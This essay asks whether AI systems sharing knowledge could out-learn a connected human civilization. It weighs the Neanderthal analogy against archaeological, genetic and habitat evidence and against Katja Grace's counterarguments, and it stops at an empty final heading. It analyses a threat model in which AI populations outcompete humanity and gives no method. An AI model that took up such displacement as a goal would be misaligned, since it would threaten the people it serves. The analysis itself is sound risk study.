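# Would AI systems out-learn a connected human civilization? The Neanderthal comparison examined

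## What does it mean for AI to learn collectively better than people?

Collective learning is the process by which a population discovers, shares and retains knowledge, so that its members together know far more than any of them could have worked out alone. Anthropologists use the idea to explain how humans came to live in almost every habitat on land. Some writers on artificial intelligence now use it to forecast what will happen when AI systems learn from one another. Their forecast relies on a comparison with the Neanderthals, who disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after *Homo sapiens* had spread into Europe. One explanation is that *Homo sapiens* had wider networks, which connected more people over greater distances and spread more techniques among them. If AI systems come to share knowledge much better than people do, people might end up in the Neanderthals' position.

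The explanation is a hypothesis that Joseph Henrich, a professor of human evolutionary biology at Harvard, sets out in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*. He points out that Neanderthals had larger brains than the newcomers, but their DNA suggests that they lived in very small groups, while the newcomers' DNA suggests a larger population. He says nobody knows exactly what set off the newcomers' expansion.

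### Cumulative culture and the collective brain

Many animals learn from each other, as when songbirds pick up local dialects or apes pick up ways of foraging. Cumulative culture goes further, building up knowledge and technique over generations until no one person could have invented them alone. Colagè and d’Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, describe the "ratchet effect" behind it, in which people build on what others devised before them instead of starting over. They think the description may also fit several earlier human species, so Neanderthals may have differed from *Homo sapiens* only in degree.

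The usual illustration comes from King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. In May 1845 Sir John Franklin, a veteran of three Arctic expeditions, left England with two ships to find the Northwest Passage. They had steam engines, internal heating, more than a thousand books and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships off the island in September 1846. Franklin died the following June, and in April 1848 the 105 survivors abandoned the ships and set off on foot for the mainland. None of the 129 men on the expedition came home. Starvation, scurvy and cold killed them, and lead from their tinned food may have contributed.

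The Netsilik Inuit had by then lived in the area for centuries. Their name for the island's main harbour means "lots of fat". The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen, who spent two winters there from 1903, sought instruction from the Netsilik, who taught him to make clothes from skins, catch seals and drive a dog sled. His expedition survived both winters and then completed the first voyage through the passage. According to *The Changing Landscape of Arctic Traditional Food* (Lougheed, 2010), Amundsen also credited what he had learned from Inuit for his success at the South Pole in 1911.

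Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) use the case in *The cultural niche* to argue that intelligence alone does not explain human success. They illustrate this with a winter seal hunt. Seals keep breathing holes open in the sea ice, and the hunters work as a team to watch as many holes as possible. Each hunter opens the icy crust of a hole, smells the inside to check that a seal still uses it, and feels out the shape of the chamber with a curved piece of antler to plan his thrust. He covers most of the hole with snow, hangs a bit of down over the gap, and waits, sometimes for hours, until the down moves. His harpoon has a detachable head on a braided sinew line so that he can hold the seal after striking it. A person can learn each of these steps from someone who knows it, but working out the whole sequence alone, along with the clothing, the lamps and the snow houses, before the food runs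 out would be much harder.

Henrich told Maclean's, in *Humans' capacity for culture is the key to our success*, that the men died because Franklin thought the Inuit ignorant savages and would not consult them. *Going native in the north* (2009) questions that assumption because nobody has found detailed records from the expedition, so there is no direct evidence of what its members thought of Inuit skills or whether they tried them. Inuit groups in the region were also small and the land was poor, so a party of 105 might have starved there even with every Netsilik skill. The case still supports a narrower claim, that experienced and well-equipped men spent more than a year and a half in the ice without reinventing what people on the same island already knew.

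Michael Muthukrishna and Henrich call a population whose members innovate by learning from one another a "collective brain". *Innovation in the collective brain* (2016) traces new ideas to lucky accidents, small improvements and the combination of previously separate ideas. At least 22 people had invented incandescent light bulbs before Edison and Swan made theirs a commercial success. On this account, the rate of innovation depends on how many others each person can learn from, how faithfully people copy, and how much they vary.

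An earlier model of Henrich's makes the dependence exact. Each learner in a new generation copies the most skilled person available. Copying is imperfect, so the average learner falls short of that person by some amount α. Learners also vary, by an amount β, and a lucky or inventive few end up better than the person they copied. For the probability distribution that Henrich chose, the best of *N* learners will on average beat the average learner by β ln *N*. From one generation to the next, the expected change in the population's best skill is therefore

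β ln *N* − α

The skill improves if the result is positive and decays if it is negative. When the copying loss is six times the variation, it takes about 400 learners to maintain the skill, so a band of 100 will gradually lose it even though its members are no less able. The result depends on the logarithm of *N*, so multiplying the population by ten adds the same amount whether it starts at a hundred or a million. Reducing copying loss can easily have a larger effect. This matters for any argument that relies on running huge numbers of AI systems, especially since *N* counts learners who vary independently, and a thousand copies making the same attempt would count as one.

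The evidence for an effect of population size is fairly good, but it does not establish a law. Muthukrishna and Henrich cite a study of Oceanic islands in which larger and better connected populations had more tools and more complex tools. They also cite three independent sets of laboratory experiments in which groups with more people to copy built up more skill. However, *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reviews findings that music and language do not clearly evolve faster in larger populations, that large groups are sometimes less innovative than small ones, and that a network's structure may matter more than its size.

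### The argument for an AI advantage

Many copies of an AI model can run at once, and each running copy is called an instance. An instance that works on a task over many steps, using tools if needed, is called an AI agent. The argument that AI will out-learn humanity has three premises, and different evidence is relevant to each.

1. Human power comes mainly from shared learning. Franklin's men count in favour of this. So would a large difference between the networks of Neanderthals and those of the Upper Paleolithic, the period in Europe from roughly 45,000 to 12,000 years ago that archaeologists associate mainly with *Homo sapiens*.
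2. AI instances can share more of what they learn than people can. To test this one has to ask what copies of a model could pass to each other that people cannot, and also whether groups of AI agents accumulate any knowledge now.
3. A population that learns better together outgrows its neighbour, as *Homo sapiens* outgrew the Neanderthals. Whether this carries over to AI depends on what the human network can do by itself, on whether AI tools improve it, and on whether people would keep access to what AI systems learn.

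If all three hold, AI's collective knowledge will outgrow humanity's. Patel put a version of this to Henrich, suggesting that people would look like the isolated population of Tasmania next to such systems.

Even if shared learning is important, there is reason to doubt that AI systems would out-learn humanity. Neanderthals lived in small groups and had no writing, whereas AI systems would meet a civilization that has writing, laboratories, archives and the internet, and already uses AI tools in research. The fair comparison is with the human baseline, meaning what humanity can learn and do together with its institutions, records and tools. The collective learning gap (the difference in how fast two populations add to, keep and use shared knowledge) might then be far smaller than it was in the Paleolithic. A smaller gap could still be dangerous, so whether people would be safe is a separate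 question from how large the gap is.

### Grace on individual intelligence

The reply relies heavily on an argument that Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, made in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), which looks for holes in the standard argument that AI threatens human existence. Introductions to that standard argument often claim that humanity triumphed over other species because it was more intelligent, and infer that something even more intelligent would triumph over humanity. Grace thinks this reasoning is wrong about where human power comes from.

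She imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice might struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks, furniture and electronics from across the oceans. The intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them produced most of what Bob has. Bob also benefits from better coordination, since he has banks and instant messaging, while Alice had at best an occasional meeting of several tribes. Within one society, individual intelligence seems to make little difference, since geniuses today live much as average people do.

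So an AI with the intelligence of one person and nothing else would be in Alice's position. To be in Bob's, it would need humanity's accumulated knowledge and a place in society. Reading the internet might supply most of the knowledge, though people also learn by copying customs and by using things, such as factories, that embody work nobody wrote down. Bob's power also depends on whether others employ him, pay him and listen to him, and people may choose not to do the same for AI systems.

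Grace then asks what extra intelligence would add. A person twice as clever as everyone else does not get technology twice as good, but can buy more of the same technology. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, and the arrival of John von Neumann, an exceptionally able mathematician, did not drastically shorten the work. In her estimate, someone who expects an entity somewhat smarter than a person to produce better weapons than such a project is wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand. The figure is rough because it counts builders and plant workers along with physicists, though the project needed them too. She accepts that in some fields everything depends on the best single mind. If no human can solve a particular mathematics problem, then humanity cannot solve it either, and the first AI to solve it has overtaken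 the whole species by a small margin.

She also doubts that moderately superhuman systems would hoard their discoveries. Households today sell their labour and buy what they need from a shared pool rather than trying to build a rival civilization. AI systems would probably contribute to that pool too, with the proceeds going to their owners.

This is a strong objection to the idea that a lone AI genius could overpower the world, but a much weaker one to the idea that a large population of AI systems could. Grace concedes that a set of systems more capable together than a great many people could make great progress. Her best guess is that AI systems would easily beat people at extracting information from humanity's stockpile and at coordinating with each other. If so, she writes, AI may be better placed to compete than the argument from individual intelligence implied. She gives no measurements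 to support this guess. But it is the second premise of the argument for an AI advantage, and Grace is one of that argument's more careful critics. Most of the disagreement is about how large the difference would be.

Grace also argues in the reply that AI's advantage depends on which people it is compared with. An AI agent that made pictures would have been far faster than an artist of 2015 but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of late 2022, who had image generators. If people keep getting tools with the same abilities as the agents, the agents may never pull far ahead. Grace lists reasons why they still might: some abilities may not exist in tool form, an agent can fit every step to its final goal, and using one's own abilities is smoother than operating a tool. She expects this smoothness to matter mainly in brief, fast tasks, and little in something like a large scientific project.

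### Six dimensions of the gap

"Better at collective learning" can mean several things, and a population can be ahead in one of them and behind in another.

| Dimension | What it measures | A human case |
|---|---|---|
| Number of learners | How many minds are trying things, discounted where they all try the same thing | Larger island populations in Oceania had more tools |
| Connection | How many others each learner can learn from | The Dorset people of the Arctic spread out, lost contact and began to lose technology |
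| Fidelity of copying | How much of a skill survives each transfer | The best seal hunter's pupils mostly end up worse than he is |
| Speed | How long it takes a learner to acquire and use what others know | Hunters are fastest in their early twenties but hunt best at 36 to 40 |
| Retention | Whether knowledge outlasts the people who hold it | The Polar Inuit forgot how to build kayaks |
| Separation | How far one population is cut off from what the other knows | Amundsen learned from the Netsilik; Franklin's men apparently did not |

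The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland show how abruptly a group can lose knowledge. According to Boyd and colleagues, an epidemic in the 1820s apparently killed the group's older and more knowledgeable members. Custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. For about forty years the group had no kayaks, fishing spears or bows, and its numbers fell. People remembered these tools but could not make them. Around 1862, a party of Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their population grew again.

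More is not always better on these dimensions. Muthukrishna and Henrich warn that when everyone can copy the same successful person, variety falls and there is less to recombine, although they think human societies are still far from that point. Perfect copying also preserves mistakes. In 1824 a Greenland hunter named Jens Reimer fixed a wooden plate to the stern of his kayak in imitation of a European ship's rudder, but it worked badly. Younger hunters made even cruder copies and hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment, where the plates turned out to steady the kayak well enough to fire a gun from it.

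Separation differs from the other five because it describes a relation between two populations, and low separation can make up for deficits in all the others. Amundsen could not have matched in a lifetime the knowledge the Netsilik had accumulated over centuries, but he learned what he needed in two winters with them because they were willing to teach him.

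## How different were Neanderthal and Upper Paleolithic networks?

The reply to the Neanderthal comparison assumes a large gap between Neanderthal and Upper Paleolithic networks. Nobody can measure that gap directly, because lessons and conversations leave no physical trace. Researchers infer it from how far people carried stone, how closely related Neanderthal parents were, and where the land could have supported groups near enough to meet. On the whole, this evidence favours wider networks in the Upper Paleolithic, but it is much less clear how much wider they were. The most striking finds date from long after the Neanderthals disappeared.

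### How far stone travelled

Paleolithic people made many of their blades and weapon tips from chert, a fine-grained rock that includes flint. If a piece of chert is found far from where it formed, people must have carried it there, so the distance is the minimum reach of one person or a chain of people.

In *Far-reaching hunter-gatherer networks during the Last Glacial Maximum in Western Europe*, Sánchez de la Torre, Mangado and colleagues (2026) traced where the stone at Peña Capón, a rock shelter in central Spain, came from. They first examined 1,041 pieces under a microscope. Texture and tiny fossils indicate whether a chert formed in, say, a lake or an evaporating basin, which narrows the possible sources. They then compared the chemistry of 103 pieces with that of samples from the candidate outcrops. A laser vaporised a line about a tenth of a millimetre wide on each piece, and a mass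 spectrometer measured some thirty elements in the vapour. The most useful elements are those whose amounts differ most between outcrops. For the jasper-like cherts, boron, aluminium and rubidium separated a Spanish formation from one in southwest France, and the team could see which group each artefact fell into.

In most layers, more than 70 percent of the stone was chert from the surrounding region, including outcrops that people could visit and return from in a day or two. A smaller share came from the Duero and Ebro basins, roughly nine or ten days away. This fits the wider European record, in which people of both periods got most of their stone locally or regionally. Archaeologists rarely propose that stone was transferred more than 200 to 300 km, and most of the proposed cases date to the Upper Paleolithic.

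At least four pieces from Peña Capón, however, came from southwest France, 600 to 700 km away. No chipped stone from Paleolithic Europe is confirmed to have travelled farther. Sánchez de la Torre and colleagues estimate that walking there and back would have taken about 36 days. They doubt that anyone made the trip for the stone, which was not the best toolmaking stone found at the site. The stone in one layer came from sources spread over about 89,000 square kilometres, while even the Inuit of Baffin Island, who travel exceptionally widely, cover about 25,000 in a year. The team concludes that the French pieces passed from group to group, through at least six large clusters of bands in its illustrative model. One piece is an unfinished spear point in the leaf shape typical of the Solutrean, the tool tradition of the time. It has wear from being carried but none from use, so it may have been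 a gift.

The layers with French stone span about 1,400 years, and the team argues that people kept the connection up throughout. The evidence for this is thin, since each of the three layers contained one French piece and the other two pieces were surface finds. These finds show contact more than once, but it could have been a few episodes centuries apart rather than an unbroken link. If stone passed from neighbour to neighbour, as the team proposes, sites between the two regions should contain more French chert the closer they are to France. Archaeologists know of too few sites in between to test this.

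An object can also pass along an exchange chain without the skill needed to make it. The last owner of the spear point may never have met anyone who knew its maker. But there is some evidence that ideas travelled too. Solutrean tools are very similar across southwestern Europe, and some images in a cave 9 km from Peña Capón strongly resemble cave art in southwest France.

The French pieces reached Spain between about 25,300 and 23,900 years ago, some 15,000 years after the Neanderthals disappeared. They show how far Upper Paleolithic networks eventually extended, but provide little evidence about the networks of the people Neanderthals met.

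Neanderthals also sometimes moved stone long distances. Archaeologists once thought that Neanderthal stone in western Europe travelled no more than about 100 km. In *Circulations sur plusieurs centaines de kilomètres durant le Paléolithique moyen*, Slimak and Giraud (2007) describe flint at Champ Grand, a Neanderthal site in France, that came from at least 250 km away. They put the real distance at more than 400 km and find that the people there planned well ahead in managing the stone they carried. Archaeologists often treat distances above 200 to 300 km as evidence of a social network, because they exceed the yearly range of a single band. By that standard, the Champ Grand flint is evidence of a network too, although a group that moved camp over several seasons could also have brought it.

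The journey to Peña Capón was about one and a half to three times as long, depending on which of the two Champ Grand figures one uses. These are two exceptional cases, and a single traveller or a lucky exchange can set a record. How often each population made such transfers would be a better measure, but the counts depend on where archaeologists have looked. They usually survey the outcrops around a site and often have little contact with colleagues in distant regions. The Peña Capón team sampled French outcrops only because the unfinished spear point resembled no known Spanish stone. Without that clue, the team would have assigned some of the other French pieces, which looked different, to a Spanish source or to none. Other collections from either period may contain stone from distant sources that nobody has recognised.

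Connection also varied within the Upper Paleolithic. *Multivariate analyses of Aurignacian and Gravettian personal ornaments support cultural continuity* (d'Errico, Baker and colleagues, 2025) compared beads and pendants from sites of two successive traditions, the Aurignacian (about 42,000 to 34,000 years ago) and the Gravettian (about 34,000 to 24,000 years ago). Aurignacian sites with similar ornaments form smaller geographical clusters than Gravettian ones, which suggests that networks widened when the Gravettian began. Beads are evidence of shared taste and perhaps of group identity, but researchers disagree about how much can be inferred from them. An earlier analysis of Aurignacian beads found fourteen clusters in Europe and interpreted them as ethnic and linguistic groups, while a later analysis of the same data concluded that the beads could not identify such groups. If d'Errico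 and colleagues are right, the *Homo sapiens* who overlapped with the last Neanderthals were less connected than their descendants.

### Neanderthal mating networks

DNA gives information about who had children with whom. A person inherits one copy of each chromosome from each parent. If the parents were related, some stretches of the two copies are identical because they come from the same recent ancestor. Every generation breaks these stretches up, so long ones mean the parents were close relatives, while many short ones mean the population had been small for a long time.

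Two well-preserved Neanderthal genomes come from caves in the Altai mountains of southern Siberia. One is about 120,000 years old and the other about 60,000, and each has many long stretches where its two copies of the DNA are identical. Lower-quality genomes from eleven Neanderthals in one of the caves also show close kinship and little diversity. Writers who describe Neanderthals as living in small inbred bands rely heavily on evidence from this region, which was at the eastern edge of the Neanderthal range.

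Neanderthal networks are usually contrasted with the one at Sunghir, an Upper Paleolithic burial site east of Moscow. Sánchez de la Torre and colleagues cite Sunghir as evidence of a large mating network whose members moved around a lot and, like recent hunter-gatherers, avoided inbreeding by finding partners outside their own band. The contrast is real, but the Sunghir people lived several thousand years after the last Neanderthals, and the Neanderthals in the comparison lived at the far edge of the Neanderthal range. It would be more useful to compare *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals who lived in the same part of Europe at about the same time.

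Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, provide the Neanderthal half of that comparison. They recovered DNA from 27 Neanderthal remains less than about 52,500 years old, mostly from the Meuse basin in Belgium and the rest from France. Several bones belonged to the same person, and Nature Asia's *The genetic diversity of the last northwestern Neanderthals* (2026) puts the number of individuals at 11 or more. One of them, a woman from Goyet cave who lived about 45,000 years ago, yielded a high-quality genome. It has no excess of long stretches where the DNA from her two parents is identical, so there is no sign that they were closely related. The same is true of a Neanderthal from Vindija in Croatia who lived at about the same time.

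The team also looked for relatives among the 15 least contaminated bones. Apart from bones of the same person, it found no pair as closely related as first cousins. Neanderthals from different sites in the Meuse basin differed little genetically. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues conclude that these Neanderthals lived in larger or better-connected groups than those in the Altai.

The "or" in that conclusion matters because a small band that regularly finds partners among its neighbours can look genetically the same as one large group. The absence of relatives at Goyet is also weaker evidence than it seems. The dead there were mostly women and children whom other people had butchered and eaten, and chemical traces in the victims' bones suggest that they came from elsewhere. They were probably not a family, and the researchers decline to draw conclusions from them about how Neanderthal groups were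 organised. The woman's genome is therefore the main evidence against inbreeding in Belgium.

An outside scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The last Neanderthals in northwestern Europe had greater genetic diversity* thinks the study's main limitation is perhaps that it covers only one region. Bossoms Mesa explains in Live Science's *Some of the last surviving Neanderthals were remarkably diverse* that samples from warmer places such as Iberia and Italy are harder to analyse because ancient DNA survives better in the cold.

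Even with these reservations, the Altai Neanderthals can no longer represent all Neanderthals. But the Neanderthals of Belgium still do not appear to have been a large population by modern standards. The two copies of the Goyet woman's genome differ at about 15 positions in every 100,000, which is within the known Neanderthal range and far below what is normal in people today. Her population had also separated from the Croatian one about 54,000 years ago, many generations before either individual was born. This suggests that groups exchanged partners within a region and much less often between distant regions. Upper Paleolithic people seem to have been better connected over long distances, since DNA from the Gravettian suggests links across the whole continent, but the Gravettian began after the Neanderthals had disappeared.

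*Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026), published three months earlier, gives a less favourable impression of late Neanderthals. The researchers analysed mitochondrial DNA, a small, separate part of the genome that children inherit only from their mothers, using ten new sequences and 49 others. Earlier Neanderthals belonged to several maternal lineages, but almost all the late ones, from Spain to the Caucasus, belonged to a single lineage that began to diversify about 65,000 years ago. The researchers think Neanderthals retreated to a small area in southwestern France during a cold period and then spread out again.

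Descent from one small group would produce such similar DNA across a continent even if the branches never met again, so the similarity does not show constant contact. A scientist quoted in Archaeology Magazine's *Study Tracks Genetic Lineages of Europe's Last Neanderthals* thinks the branches may have had little contact. He points out that Neanderthal artefacts vary a good deal across Europe, as expected if isolated groups had developed their own methods. The two studies are compatible if groups within each region were in contact but rarely dealt with other regions. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues think the connections they found probably came from occasional periods when the region opened up.

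The best-known candidate for extreme isolation is a Neanderthal nicknamed Thorin, from Mandrin cave in the Rhône valley. His remains date to around 50,000 years ago, but his maternal lineage had split from that of most late Neanderthals long before, which suggests that his people were isolated. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues have found the same lineage in a tooth from Couvin in Belgium, so it was not confined to one valley. The dates are also uncertain, because the researchers' estimates from DNA alone put both individuals at more than 100,000 years old. If that is right, the lineage is unusual only because it is early, and Thorin is not evidence for or against isolation among the last Neanderthals.

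DNA also provides evidence of how separate the two populations were. All 13 *Homo sapiens* individuals from Eurasia before 40,000 years ago whose genomes have been sequenced had Neanderthal ancestry, and four of them had a Neanderthal ancestor only four to ten generations back. But none of the 16 Neanderthals with usable DNA from the last 10,000 years of the species shows recent *Homo sapiens* ancestry. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that the children of mixed couples grew up mainly in *Homo sapiens* groups. In that case, any knowledge these families shared would have ended up mostly in those groups. This is speculative, since people can exchange techniques without having children together, or have children together without exchanging techniques.

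### Networks inferred from habitat

Burke, Pomeroy and colleagues (2026) took a third approach in *Spatial resilience and population replacement in Europe during MIS 3*, using the kind of model that conservation biologists use to predict where a species can live. Such a model identifies the conditions shared by the places where archaeologists have found a population, then scores all other places by how well they match. Burke and colleagues did this for Neanderthals and for Aurignacian *Homo sapiens*, in both the colder and the milder phases of the period. They then picked out the best regions for each population and reconstructed the networks that could have joined those regions.

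Good habitat for both Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* lasted through the swings in climate, so Burke and colleagues reject climate stress alone as the cause of the Neanderthals' extinction. In some core regions, notably in southwestern Europe, a population could have survived bad periods and spread again when conditions improved. Burke describes the links between regions as a safety net, according to the news site ScienceAlert. Groups in contact could tell each other where the animals were, form partnerships, and use each other's land in a crisis. In the models, the best Neanderthal regions were less well connected than those of *Homo sapiens*.

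The conclusions differ by region. In western Europe, the two populations' core regions overlapped, and *Homo sapiens* may have played a more active part in the Neanderthals' disappearance by displacing or absorbing them. In southeastern Europe, the Neanderthal regions were far apart and only weakly linked, so a run of bad luck, a shortage of people, or absorption into *Homo sapiens* groups might have been enough to end them. The overlap at any one time was at most about 5 percent, which is evidence against competition for land being the main cause, though Burke and colleagues do not rule out that competition mattered in some places.

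These networks consist of routes that people could have taken, and no object or genome in the analysis shows that anyone did. Two groups in neighbouring regions may have avoided each other for centuries, and people may have crossed poor habitat to reach friends on the far side. Peña Capón, though much later, shows the risk of ruling out contact because conditions were harsh. Stone arrived there from France across several mountain ranges during one of the coldest spells of the Ice Age, although some researchers had thought inland Spain too harsh at the time to support extensive social networks. The models also depend on a patchy record of known sites. A region with few known sites may have had few people, or few excavations.

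A separate EU-funded project reached a similar conclusion by simulation. According to its summary on CORDIS, the European Commission's research portal, food supply determined where Neanderthals could persist, and the arrival and connectivity of *Homo sapiens* raised the Neanderthals' risk of extinction. Agreement between the two sets of models is mildly reassuring, but neither is direct evidence that groups met. The region-by-region results fit the genetics fairly well. Neanderthals in Belgium could have been in regular contact with their neighbours while having little contact with those in the Balkans.

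### Did population and connection drive cultural complexity?

Even if we knew exactly who met whom, we would not know how much faster one population learned. Henrich introduced the formula β ln *N* − α in a 2004 paper on Tasmania, where people cut off from Australia by rising seas ended up with simpler tools than their ancestors had used. He attributed the loss to a smaller pool of learners, and other researchers have since used similar models to explain the burst of new tools and art in the Upper Paleolithic. Krist Vaesen and colleagues rejected this explanation in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They argued that the models link population to culture only under implausible conditions, and that the archaeological and ethnographic evidence conflicts with the predictions. One such condition is that every learner can find and copy the best practitioner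 in the population, whereas hunter-gatherer children learn much of what they know from their parents and other close kin. This objection seems strong against inferring skill from population size alone. It is weaker against the idea that connection matters, because if people can learn only from those they meet, then meeting more people should help. The island studies and laboratory experiments that Muthukrishna and Henrich cite support the idea that connection matters, but their subjects were farming islanders and student volunteers, not Ice Age foragers. It is therefore still a reasonable hypothesis that networks played a role in the Neanderthals' disappearance, but the evidence for it is limited.

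### The size of the gap

Upper Paleolithic people probably had wider networks than Neanderthals, but how much wider is less certain. They appear to have moved stone over very long distances more often than Neanderthals did, and by the Gravettian they were connected across much of Europe. The difference looks smaller for the few thousand years when both populations lived there. Aurignacian networks seem to have been more fragmented than later ones, and at least some Neanderthals had more contact with their neighbours than the evidence from the Altai caves suggested. A fair guess is that *Homo sapiens* had a moderate advantage at that time, perhaps mostly in links between distant regions, though even a slight advantage may have been enough to replace the Neanderthals. New DNA from southern Europe could easily change this estimate.

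The evidence doesn't support any single ratio, such as "ten times better connected". The stone gives a ratio of distances for two exceptional sites. DNA reflects the pool of mates over many generations, which may differ greatly from the number of people a toolmaker could learn from. The habitat models compare possible routes. These quantities have no common unit and come from different places and dates.

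Doubling the size of a network also doesn't multiply its rate of learning by a fixed factor. Suppose Henrich's model is right and a skill needs about 400 learners to survive, as in the earlier example. A population of 300 learners would slowly lose the skill, while one of 600 would improve it. With 3,000 and 6,000 learners, the ratio is the same, but both populations would improve the skill, the larger only about a third faster. To know which case applied to the Neanderthals, we would need to know how many people each of them could learn from and how much skill was lost in each act of copying. Stone, DNA and habitat provide no direct measure of that loss.

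## What does the human network do without AI?

Paleolithic networks left few traces, but UN agencies and governments count parts of the modern one every year. *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (Rodriguez Louro and Rodger, 2026) shares Grace's view that human ability is mainly collective, and concludes that talk of AI surpassing human intelligence is more hype than insight. That conclusion goes too far, because a high human baseline means AI systems have further to go but does not show how fast they are approaching it. The article also assumes that AI systems work in isolation, although developers already run agents in groups.

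### The size of the network

The UN's telecommunications agency, ITU (2026), estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76 percent of the world's population, use the internet. The number was just over a billion in 2005, and the share passed one half in 2019, according to ABC Color's *La tasa de personas conectadas a internet en el mundo* (2026). About 2 billion people are still offline. Internet use is 93 percent in high-income countries and 32 percent in low-income countries.

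In 2024, 88 percent of people aged 15 and over were literate, as were 93 percent of those aged 15 to 24, according to UNESCO figures in the UN Statistics Division's *Extended Report 2026 Goal 4* (2026). UN DESA's *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world* reports that 739 million people still lack basic literacy, two-thirds of them women.

Far fewer people do research for a living. The UN Statistics Division's *Extended Report 2026 Goal 9* (2026), again using UNESCO figures, gives 1,486 researchers per million people in 2023, up from 1,141 in 2015. These are full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on research count as one. In a world of about 8.1 billion people, that is roughly 12 million researchers. Europe and Northern America have 4,358 per million people, while sub-Saharan Africa has 88.

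Researchers published about 3.5 million science and engineering articles in 2024, up from 2.2 million in 2014, according to *Discovery* (2026) by NCSES, the US government's statistics agency for science. The count covers peer-reviewed journals and selected conference proceedings, and the agency removes outlets without substantive peer review (NCSES, 2025). Some worthless articles probably still get through. Businesses known as paper mills sell authorship of fraudulent articles, and their output reportedly doubles every year and a half. The count also leaves out preprints and research that companies keep private. Researchers used AI tools for some of the recent articles, so the figures do not describe a network entirely without AI.

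### What writing, markets and science add

Writing keeps knowledge outside people's heads. The Polar Inuit lost the kayak when the people who could build it died, because the survivors had nothing to consult. Written instructions might not have been enough to make a good kayak, but they would have helped the survivors work out how to build one sooner. A text also lets someone learn from a person who died centuries ago without relying on a chain of apprentices.

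Scribes copied manuscripts one at a time and added their own mistakes. A printer makes thousands of identical copies, so readers in different cities can discuss the same page and report the same error. On the internet, another copy is almost free and arrives in seconds, so one person's discovery can reach everyone online directly from the source. In the Upper Paleolithic, a technique that spread over hundreds of kilometres probably passed from band to band, as the French stone found at Peña Capón seems to have done. If each handover preserved 90 percent of a technique, six handovers would preserve 53 percent.

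Markets let people use knowledge that they don't have. A seal hunter had to understand his harpoon, his clothes and the ice, while a surgeon can buy a scalpel without understanding steel. Prices also pass on some information about events elsewhere. The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the example of tin in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. If a source of tin fails, the price rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less of it even if they never hear why. But buyers don't learn from the price how to make the product, so they depend on the seller's willingness to trade.

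Science adds a way of finding mistakes, mainly because rivals have a reason to look for them. In September 2011 the OPERA physics group announced that neutrinos sent from CERN, near Geneva, to a laboratory in Italy had arrived about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. Other physicists doubted it at once. Within six months OPERA had found a badly connected fibre-optic cable, and a competing group in the same laboratory had measured the neutrinos travelling at the speed of light.

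Few results attract that much scrutiny. *Scientists in silico?* (2017) describes a model of competing laboratories in which false findings persist even though nobody cheats. Careless methods produce more publications, the laboratories that publish most train more of the next generation, and their students copy the methods. This is a form of cultural evolution, so the same process that improved the harpoon can make research worse when laboratories are rewarded for quantity. Competition corrects errors much more reliably when a result matters to a rival.

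### Why reach is not uptake

A network's reach is the number of people who can get a piece of knowledge through it. Uptake is when someone learns that knowledge well enough to use it. The difference shows up even in internet figures. According to ITU, 97 percent of people live within range of at least a 3G mobile signal, but only 76 percent go online. Cost is one reason. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan typically costs 6.1 percent of average income, about five times the share in the median country worldwide.

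Going online doesn't guarantee that people learn from what's there, either. The UN Statistics Division's latest global estimate, for 2019, is that only 58 percent of pupils reached the minimum standard in reading by the end of primary school. In the countries that collect data on digital skills, 76 percent of internet users have at least basic skills in finding and handling information. That figure comes from surveys of whether people have recently done certain tasks, so it may miss some who could do them but had no need to.

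Experts are limited by time instead. The psychologist Marc Brysbaert combined 190 studies in 2019 and found that adults read English non-fiction at about 240 words a minute. At that speed, a 6,000-word article takes 25 minutes without pausing to think. A biologist who did nothing else for 2,000 working hours a year would finish 4,800 articles. The NCSES figures imply that researchers published more than 400,000 in biology and biomedicine in 2024, so she would have read about one in ninety. *Scientists in silico?* argues that whole teams cannot keep up with all the work relevant to them either. Since reading speed has not changed, the fraction of all articles that one person could read fell by more than a third between 2014 and 2024.

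Most articles are irrelevant to any given reader, and summaries and colleagues help her find the ones that matter. But she needs years of training to understand those articles, and the training gets longer as knowledge grows. The economist Benjamin Jones found that American inventors were becoming older at their first patent, more specialised, and more likely to work in teams. Specialisation keeps the training manageable but makes it harder to notice that another field has already solved one's problem, so some researchers repeat work without knowing it. Some of this repetition is wasted effort, but it can also confirm a result.

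Knowledge can also arrive late or not at all. *Accelerating Scientific Publication in Biology* (2015) attributes part of the delay to authors who submit a paper to one journal after another until one accepts it, and to referees who each ask for more experiments. Posting a preprint avoids most of this wait. Secrecy is harder to overcome. NCSES estimates that businesses carried out 77 percent of American research and development in 2024, and a company that publishes everything it learns may lose its advantage. Language is another barrier. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger report that around 80 percent of online content is in ten languages.

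Even when knowledge is published, institutions may be slow to act on it. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave different remedies to pairs of sailors with scurvy, and the two who received oranges and lemons recovered best. He published the result in 1753, but the Royal Navy did not begin to issue lemon juice generally until 1795. In the 1860s it switched to West Indian limes, which contain much less vitamin C. Nobody yet knew why citrus juice worked, so the Navy did not realise that the change mattered, and scurvy broke out again on its Arctic expedition of 1875.

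Knowledge spreads faster today, but coordination is still a common complaint. UNESCO surveyed research projects in its programme on science for sustainable development, and 40 percent named coordination rather than funding as their main barrier, according to WAM's *Persistent divides on science threaten to leave developing nations behind* (2026). These projects may not be typical, because they all belong to one programme.

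### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

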